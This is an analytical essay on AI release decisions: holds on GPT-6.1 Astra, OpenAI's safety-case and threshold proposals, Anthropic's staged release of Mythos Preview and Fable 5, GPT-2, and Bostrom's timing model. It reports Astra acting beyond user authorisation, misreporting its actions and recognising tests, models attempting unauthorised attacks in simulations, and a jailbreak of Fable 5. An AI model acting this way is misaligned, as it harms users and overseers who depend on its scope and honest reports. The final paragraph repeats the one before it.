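OpenAI therefore gave Astra its highest danger rating and started selling it within the same week. This is consistent with the framework, because a Critical rating calls for safeguards and OpenAI judged that it had them. Rodriguez says the model's testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it could often recognise a test, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Her account is a short summary in a podcast, so it does not show how strongly the testers objected. If her account is accurate, OpenAI did not apply the rule implied by a safety case, that a developer must wait until it can show its model is safe.

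### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

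The faults may have come with an improvement in persistence. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what Jain called model laziness, a tendency to make less effort when a task becomes difficult, and the new model did better on that measure. A more persistent model is also more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. Mint reported that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and keeping the model from unsafe or unauthorised actions.

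OpenAI held this model back because of its behaviour, whereas the August holds were over a dangerous skill. That difference may explain why only one of the two Astras reached customers. A filter can block a customer's request for help with a cyberattack, but it does little about a model that gives a false account of its own work.

The difference between the two models is still hard for outsiders to judge. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters for those tests, according to The Next Web, so customers would not have used the model in that state. Even so, the released model also exceeded its authority at times. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, told the Science Media Centre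 that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI cancelled or paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026) ran under the headline *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, while Mint's headline called it a pause. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* noted that OpenAI gave no new date. On 18 November OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, wording that suggests a hold with no end date.

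Barez also warned that a company could end such a hold by training the model until it passed the tests it had failed, without removing whatever caused the behaviour. He wanted evidence that any improvement extended beyond those tests. Baronchelli added that tests of a single agent cannot always predict how a group of agents will behave.

### Safety cases for training runs

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes applying conditions earlier, during training. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety argument for each frontier reinforcement learning run, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the training would be accountable for the argument and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider this in their performance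 reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for documentation of measures to avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks, and of attacks on the test environment using checkpoints from the run itself. Under the guidelines, developers should store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the run must stop.

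If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. This rule alone would not have stopped the 20 September run, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert for that run.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. The guidelines cover only RL training, not what a company must show before it uses a model internally or sells it. By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said these requirements had slowed its releases.

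### Rules that a company can rewrite

Giving several reviewers a veto is better than giving it to only one, because any reviewer with doubts can then stop a run. But all the reviewers are employees of the company, which both writes and applies the conditions.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" for managing its most serious risks. By August it considered the document outdated and was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios reported that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, so the company had a reasonable explanation for revising it. Old rules can be too weak as well as too strict, and a company must be able to revise them to correct either problem. But OpenAI was revising the framework in the same weeks that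 it was using it to decide about Astra, and no outsider had to approve the changes.

Companies can also misjudge their own evidence in good faith. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, but it disclosed halts of its own before the end of the month.

OpenAI has since proposed that the industry share its thresholds, while Anthropic's chief executive wants the government to have the power to block releases.

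### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's version in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They argue that even an AI system that did exactly what people intended could slip out of human control if it far exceeded human understanding. They therefore want a limit on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. The limit could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they ask other developers to make the same commitment.

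In the nearer term, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models passed an agreed level of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the idea builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a developer could not assume the safeguards for its last model would work for the next.

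To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ, alongside other tests, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester runs the model over a passage and records the probability p that it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. For N pieces,

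perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave each a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is therefore better.

This measure is attractive because it reduces general ability to one number, which a company can track from model to model. But Pachocki acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI has started to publish its own figures despite their commercial sensitivity, but it calculates them with internal code and outsiders cannot check them.

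The essay also omits most of the details needed to turn the idea into a rule. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

OpenAI wants a common standard because it paused in September at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful. A coordinated hold would spread that burden. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett had already proposed that failed evaluations should trigger such a hold. But *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that these agreements raise significant issues under the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, because they can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing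 exemptions offer only partial protection, so the companies would probably need the government's help even for a private arrangement.

### A government power to block a release

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the state the final decision on release. Amodei had previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices and test results, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and an early law might have missed the important ones. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous a frontier model could be in cybersecurity.

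He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation authorised by the government, would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

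Amodei limited the power to those four risks and asked for protection against political favouritism. In his November essay, he proposed also letting the government block training and internal use, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This would cover models that are never released to the public, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

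Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process could prevent contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He would still rather have the government make those judgements than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. Amodei and OpenAI agree that developers should have to show better safeguards as their models become more capable. Amodei also welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. As Diario TI points out, the two mainly disagree about whether the law or an agreement between companies should decide.

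### The case against relying on safety cases

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that outside judges would not fix the system's problems. The post considers a rule under which a company must convince third-party auditors that a deployment is safe, or halt development until it has addressed their concerns. The AI Futures Project published the post on the same day as Amodei's and OpenAI's essays.

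Westover argues that blocking only the deployments that would cause direct harm would be a mistake, even if a magic box could always identify them. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms even if it never deployed a dangerous model, and a hostile state could then build one. The rule would also take effect late, which Westover compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Slowing down now also gives rivals and foreign governments a reason to believe a company, while a promise to stop later might leave too little time to negotiate. If companies expected trouble whenever a model misbehaved, they might run fewer risky tests and release fewer models to outsiders, who would then know less about what AI can do.

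No such box exists, which leads to the second objection. Westover contends that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous development would continue with official approval. Regulators could also favour one company over another, or hold a model for so long that an adversary built a powerful one first. Westover would prefer blunt limits for now, such as barring any model less than six months old from AI research or cutting the computing power available for that research.

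If Rodriguez is right about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released it despite inconclusive evidence, as Westover would predict. But OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was only weeks away, because of its own tests. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, though, so waiting probably hurt it less than it would have hurt a company with nothing new to sell.

The best answer to Westover comes from the same group, the AI Futures Project, which wrote in August that a well-implemented system based on risk assessment "would be ideal" because it would let companies advance when they had a strong safety case and use capable models for safety research in the meantime. The group preferred numerical limits because governments can abuse or mishandle subjective assessments. But numerical limits expire or need revision, and somebody then has to decide whether a particular model is safe. A legislature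 could use both approaches, as Amodei proposes, with a waiting period for every significantly more capable model and a power to block any that still look dangerous when the period ends.

Westover's second objection also supports a stricter reading of the rule. If nobody can make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, an auditor who followed the rule would have to refuse every such model, and development would stop until the science improved. Westover wants an international ban on similar terms. The two sides disagree about whether auditors would really refuse when a finished model was waiting and the company insisted it was safe.

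## Releasing a model in stages

An auditor who must approve or refuse a finished model has to settle everything at once, when the company has the most to lose from a refusal. Staged release divides that decision into smaller ones, which the company makes as it admits more users or turns on more functions.

Supporters of staged release argue that some harms appear only when people use a model. Testers can try the kinds of misuse they have thought of, but they cannot imitate millions of people with their own purposes and software. A month with a few thousand users might therefore reveal harms that another three months in the laboratory would not. A mistake at an early stage also reaches fewer people, and the company can correct it before giving more people access. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, an account of OpenAI's first staged release, Solaiman, Brundage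 and colleagues (2019) hoped that the stages would also give researchers and the public time to adapt.

Staging might also relieve some time pressure. A company that has released something to its customers can probably resist their demands for the rest more easily than one that has released nothing.

### How the stages work

A company releasing a model in stages begins by choosing its first users. When Anthropic widened access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in June 2026, it picked organisations whose software many others rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before using the model.

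A company can also withhold functions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber skills. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how this works in Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public. Classifiers check each exchange and block those that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. As a result, the classifiers sometimes block innocent requests from ordinary programmers.

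Once people are using the model, the company watches for misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such records.

Companies have said least about what would make them move to the next stage or pull back. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard interval between stages and noted that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a worrying finding from a research partner or malicious use of the version already public could change its plans for GPT-2, but it did not specify how much of either would be enough. In 2026 Anthropic made general release of its most capable models depend on "far stronger safeguards", but did not publish a test for them. Each gap between stages is therefore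 a conditional hold, and it has the same weakness as other conditional holds if the condition is vague.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, staff worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November.

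Meanwhile, four academic research groups studied the model under agreements that could give them access to versions the public did not yet have. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

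Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the last gain was so small, OpenAI became more willing to release the largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. Its staff watched online forums and saw people discussing misuse, but found no sign that anyone had written code for it. These discussions had declined by mid-May.

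The forum monitoring was the only part of this evidence that depended on releasing the smaller versions to the public. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers could have done their work under contract while OpenAI kept every version private. The monitoring was also weakest for the most dangerous groups, since OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe states and other skilled actors. Public release did show what people would build with GPT-2, including tools for completing code and correcting grammar.

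By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five outside groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the results even if OpenAI released nothing more.

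By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. So for at least part of those nine months, it was delaying its own version of a technology that people could get elsewhere.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of technology and security companies but not to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. Anthropic believed the model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to make large cyberattacks more likely, and it wanted defenders to have time to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. The programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners.

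By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

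Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91% were real flaws but agreed with the severity rating for only 62%. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design repairs.

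Supporters of staged release hope for lessons like this. Laboratory tests can show that a model finds flaws, but the limited release also showed how long people would take to fix them. That gave Anthropic a reason to put more effort into patching before releasing the model more widely.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He was right that few flaws in open-source software had been patched, although Anthropic's report came early in the 90 days that maintainers usually have before a flaw becomes public. Mozilla's repairs are better evidence that the programme did some good, but some of the improvement may have come from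 Mozilla searching harder the second time rather than from the model.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in The Batch newsletter, compared the model's release with GPT-2's and noted that society had adjusted to the faults of later language models. The comparison is a fair warning against exaggerated fears, but the GPT-2 researchers found little sign of misuse, whereas Mythos Preview's users had found thousands of real flaws within weeks.

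The limits on access to Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since its announcement two weeks earlier. They had got in partly through one member's work for an Anthropic contractor and still had access when the story appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) said that Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

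The defenders' head start also depended on how quickly rivals caught up. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating at the start of September, about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. That date only roughly marks when OpenAI caught up, because the companies use different tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November, lists a score of 61.7% for its Mythos 5.1 on one cybersecurity benchmark and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two models attempted different tasks.

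Five months is not long for this purpose. If a maintainer learned of a flaw on 22 May, the usual 90 days ended on 20 August, less than two weeks before OpenAI's confirmation. After that, users still had to install the patch.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos Preview, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Seven days later it released one, called Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would pass queries on cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Trusted partners received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.

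Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch, so it may have finished them that week. But because it had published no test, outsiders could not check whether it had met its own condition.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone. The software developer Willison had been sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute, and he lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived (*13th June 2026*, Willison 2026).

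The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

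Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify the order. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also reported that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

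The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

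If Anthropic's tests were accurate, blocking this technique made the public only slightly safer, since anyone could have got the same results from other models. The promises to the government may matter more for later releases, because they add an outside check before a model reaches the public.

The case shows both the value and the limits of releasing a model in stages. Anthropic had let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for two months, and testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Even so, within three days of the launch, the government learned of a bypass that Anthropic then had to fix.

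### Early users and later users

Project Glasswing's partners wanted to find and repair flaws in their own software. They had little reason to trick the model into helping a criminal, and they used a version without all of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic therefore learned a lot from them about the model's abilities but little about how the public would try to get around the filters. A small group is also unlikely to encounter a rare failure, even if its members are typical users.

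Partners can be unrepresentative in other ways. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code, while open-source projects relied on volunteers. A company that tested its model only with large businesses would have expected repairs elsewhere to go much faster than they did.

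GPT-2 raised a different problem because each stage involved a larger model. If nobody misused the 124-million-parameter version, that could have been because it wrote too badly to help a propagandist. OpenAI needed its partners to test the larger versions to find out whether the next stage would be more dangerous.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board choose the early users, so that a developer could not admit only organisations like itself. The board could look for people whose languages, needs or likely complaints the developer had overlooked. The early users would probably include few criminals, so the company would still have to pay testers to imitate them.

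### Whether a company would stop

Dividing a decision into stages helps only if the company might stop at one of them. OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 about every three months until all of them were out. When it released the largest, it knew that extremists could adapt the model and that its tool for detecting GPT-2's text was not accurate enough. It had reasonable grounds for going ahead, since the largest version's text was only slightly more convincing than that of a version already available. Still, the decision shows how each stage can make the next easier to justify. A company compares each new version with the last one, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved at the start.

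Anthropic's announcements show access to its Mythos-class models widening, ending abruptly and then partly returning:

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, after security checks |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with cyber and biology functions restricted |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of trusted partners |
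| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Selected US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations that apply |

The limited release ran for eight weeks before Anthropic expanded it, and the public launch followed only one week later. Anthropic could not have learned much in that week from the 150 new organisations, some of which may not yet have passed their security checks. The expansion may have helped the defenders, but it could hardly have informed the decision to launch Fable 5.

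However, more than seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic still let only vetted organisations use that model's successor without the public version's restrictions. A developer can therefore stop expanding access to a model's dangerous functions while selling the rest of the model.

Commercial pressure can also widen access. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of computing power, but in July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *18th July 2026*, attributed the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The change is only weak evidence of whether Anthropic would drop a safety limit under the same pressure, because this limit had nothing to do with safety.

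### Taking a release back

Anthropic needed only hours to suspend Fable 5, but the suspension also interrupted the work of customers in the United States who had done nothing wrong. A company that wants to move a model back one release stage, instead of withdrawing it entirely, needs to build a way to separate users before launch.

Withdrawing a model also requires someone willing to order it, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only because the law required it to. Anthropic has since proposed that companies score jailbreaks on how much new capability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. For the most severe kind, it promises to start adding protections immediately after confirming the severity. It does not promise to withdraw the model, so the proposal would speed up repairs but set no conditions for ending a release.

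OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2, because it published the weights at every stage. If the August version had proved dangerous, OpenAI could only have held back the November version. A developer that publishes weights can still use stages to learn before each release, but it cannot undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

A company may also lose control of weights it is withholding. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. A developer can therefore reverse a staged release only while it keeps the weights secure.

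### Who gets access first

Access to a model like Mythos Preview is valuable, so choosing the first users gives some organisations an advantage over others. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need advanced cyber tools, but by early June it had offered Mythos Preview to only about 200 organisations. Its preference for software that many people depend on is easy to defend, but it meant that a small hospital or local government had to rely on its suppliers being chosen.

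In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues warned that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power and create commercial conflicts of interest. They also pointed out that each new partner makes a leak more likely. A developer that admits more people to be fairer therefore takes a greater security risk, as the contractor's role in the Mythos incident suggests.

Early users also depend on the developer's goodwill. A researcher who publishes embarrassing results might worry about losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed an independent board partly to remove that fear, but the board would help critics only if it could keep them in the programme against the developer's wishes.

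Governments can override such choices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the June order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for a set of US organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. An independent board could not have given those partners access sooner, even though some maintained software that Americans used.

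## The case against mandated delay

Some opponents of mandated delay accept that AI companies may need to slow down. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that David Sacks answered Amodei's September call for slower progress with "go ahead". Sacks was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. He admitted that he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories. He supported slowing down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

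According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks rejected two things the companies wanted from the government: a suspension of antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would override product liability. Trump objected that "whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would lose to China if Congress rushed to regulate, and wanted the companies to take the lead on safety.

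The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 3 December it met companies that had signed the White House accord, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Missing either date would not break the law. Amodei welcomes the accord but argues that a single company's withdrawal could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

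Anthropic has since done much of what Sacks suggested. Besides postponing its next training run, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Anthropic needed no permission to slow down, but it cannot slow competitors such as Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

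### Benefits and defensive uses

A release delay keeps people outside the company from using a model that could help them. If a law had kept Mythos Preview inside Anthropic for another 90 days, Mozilla could not have used it that spring to fix flaws in Firefox. Any attacker who already knew of one of those flaws would have had three more months to exploit it. Rivals not covered by the law might also release a comparable model during the delay, so that attackers got one before defenders did.

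These losses are easy to overlook because people who would have benefited from an earlier release rarely find out, whereas the victims of a bad release can complain or sue. Critics of slow drug approval raise the same problem. A law could reduce the losses by giving vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic did. Amodei's waiting period would avoid most of them, because customers could have the model immediately.

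### Bostrom's timing argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the harm of delay mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die immediately in an operation but will eventually die of the disease without one. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

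He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person, he assumes, has 40 more years to live without it. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. That startling result depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

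Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the model, each person has about a 1-in-40 chance of dying in any year before the launch, so waiting makes sense only while research removes risk faster than ordinary deaths accumulate. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk and research halves the risk every year. The first year of waiting removes 10 percentage points of risk and exposes each person to about a 2.5% chance of death, so it is clearly worthwhile. After 2.6 years the risk is down to about 3%, and waiting longer would add more risk of death before the launch than it removed from the launch itself.

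The best delay varies greatly with these two assumptions, as a selection of results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

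Waiting is pointless in the top row of the table because nobody makes the technology safer in the meantime. Supporters of conditional holds say the same about fixed waiting periods. The results also change if people value near years more than distant ones. With a 3% annual discount, the 8.1-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years.

Short delays are easier to justify in the model than the 97% figure suggests. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. About 21 million people would die in that time at the present rate, although superintelligence could not save all of them. Even so, in Bostrom's model the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

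Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, though he says that other considerations matter too. In 2003 he argued that, for someone who also counts future generations, even a very long delay can be right if it makes human extinction less likely.

Bostrom's argument also concerns the development of superintelligence, which delaying one commercial release may hardly affect. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from its customers, but that did not by itself stop research on later models. The argument is therefore stronger against limits on AI research than against release delays. Even there, he often favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

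### The American lead over China

Sacks has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", as quoted by the career advice group 80,000 Hours. On that view, even Amodei's waiting period looks like a large loss of time. In Lifland's model, that period would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If China kept its previous pace, the United States would lose at least half of a seven-month lead.

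ChinaTalk doubts that China could keep up its previous pace. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, enough for a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, cuts that lead roughly in half. Chinese developers also save money by waiting for proven techniques and cheaper training data.

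A release delay would reduce the help Chinese developers get from American models. If American companies withheld their models for an extra six months while continuing to improve them, Chinese developers would have to learn from models six months older. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow the American companies themselves, so ChinaTalk expects these to shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its computers falls behind by less than one might expect.

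The argument for release delays would fail if Chinese developers could get what they needed without public access, for example by stealing a model's weights. It would also be weaker if companies had already stopped distillation, because a delay would then deprive Chinese developers of little. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Distillers can still record the steps a model takes when it writes and tests code on a customer's computer.

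A country can also lose customers while it still has the best model. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that use of American models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose by two-thirds between May and June 2026, while use of Chinese models tripled. It attributed part of the shift to the US government's unpredictable decisions about access to Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Price probably mattered too, since an average test task cost $2.75 on Fable and $0.95 on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

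It blamed part of the shift on the US government's unpredictable decisions about access to Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Price probably also mattered, since an average test task cost $2.75 on Fable and $0.95 on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

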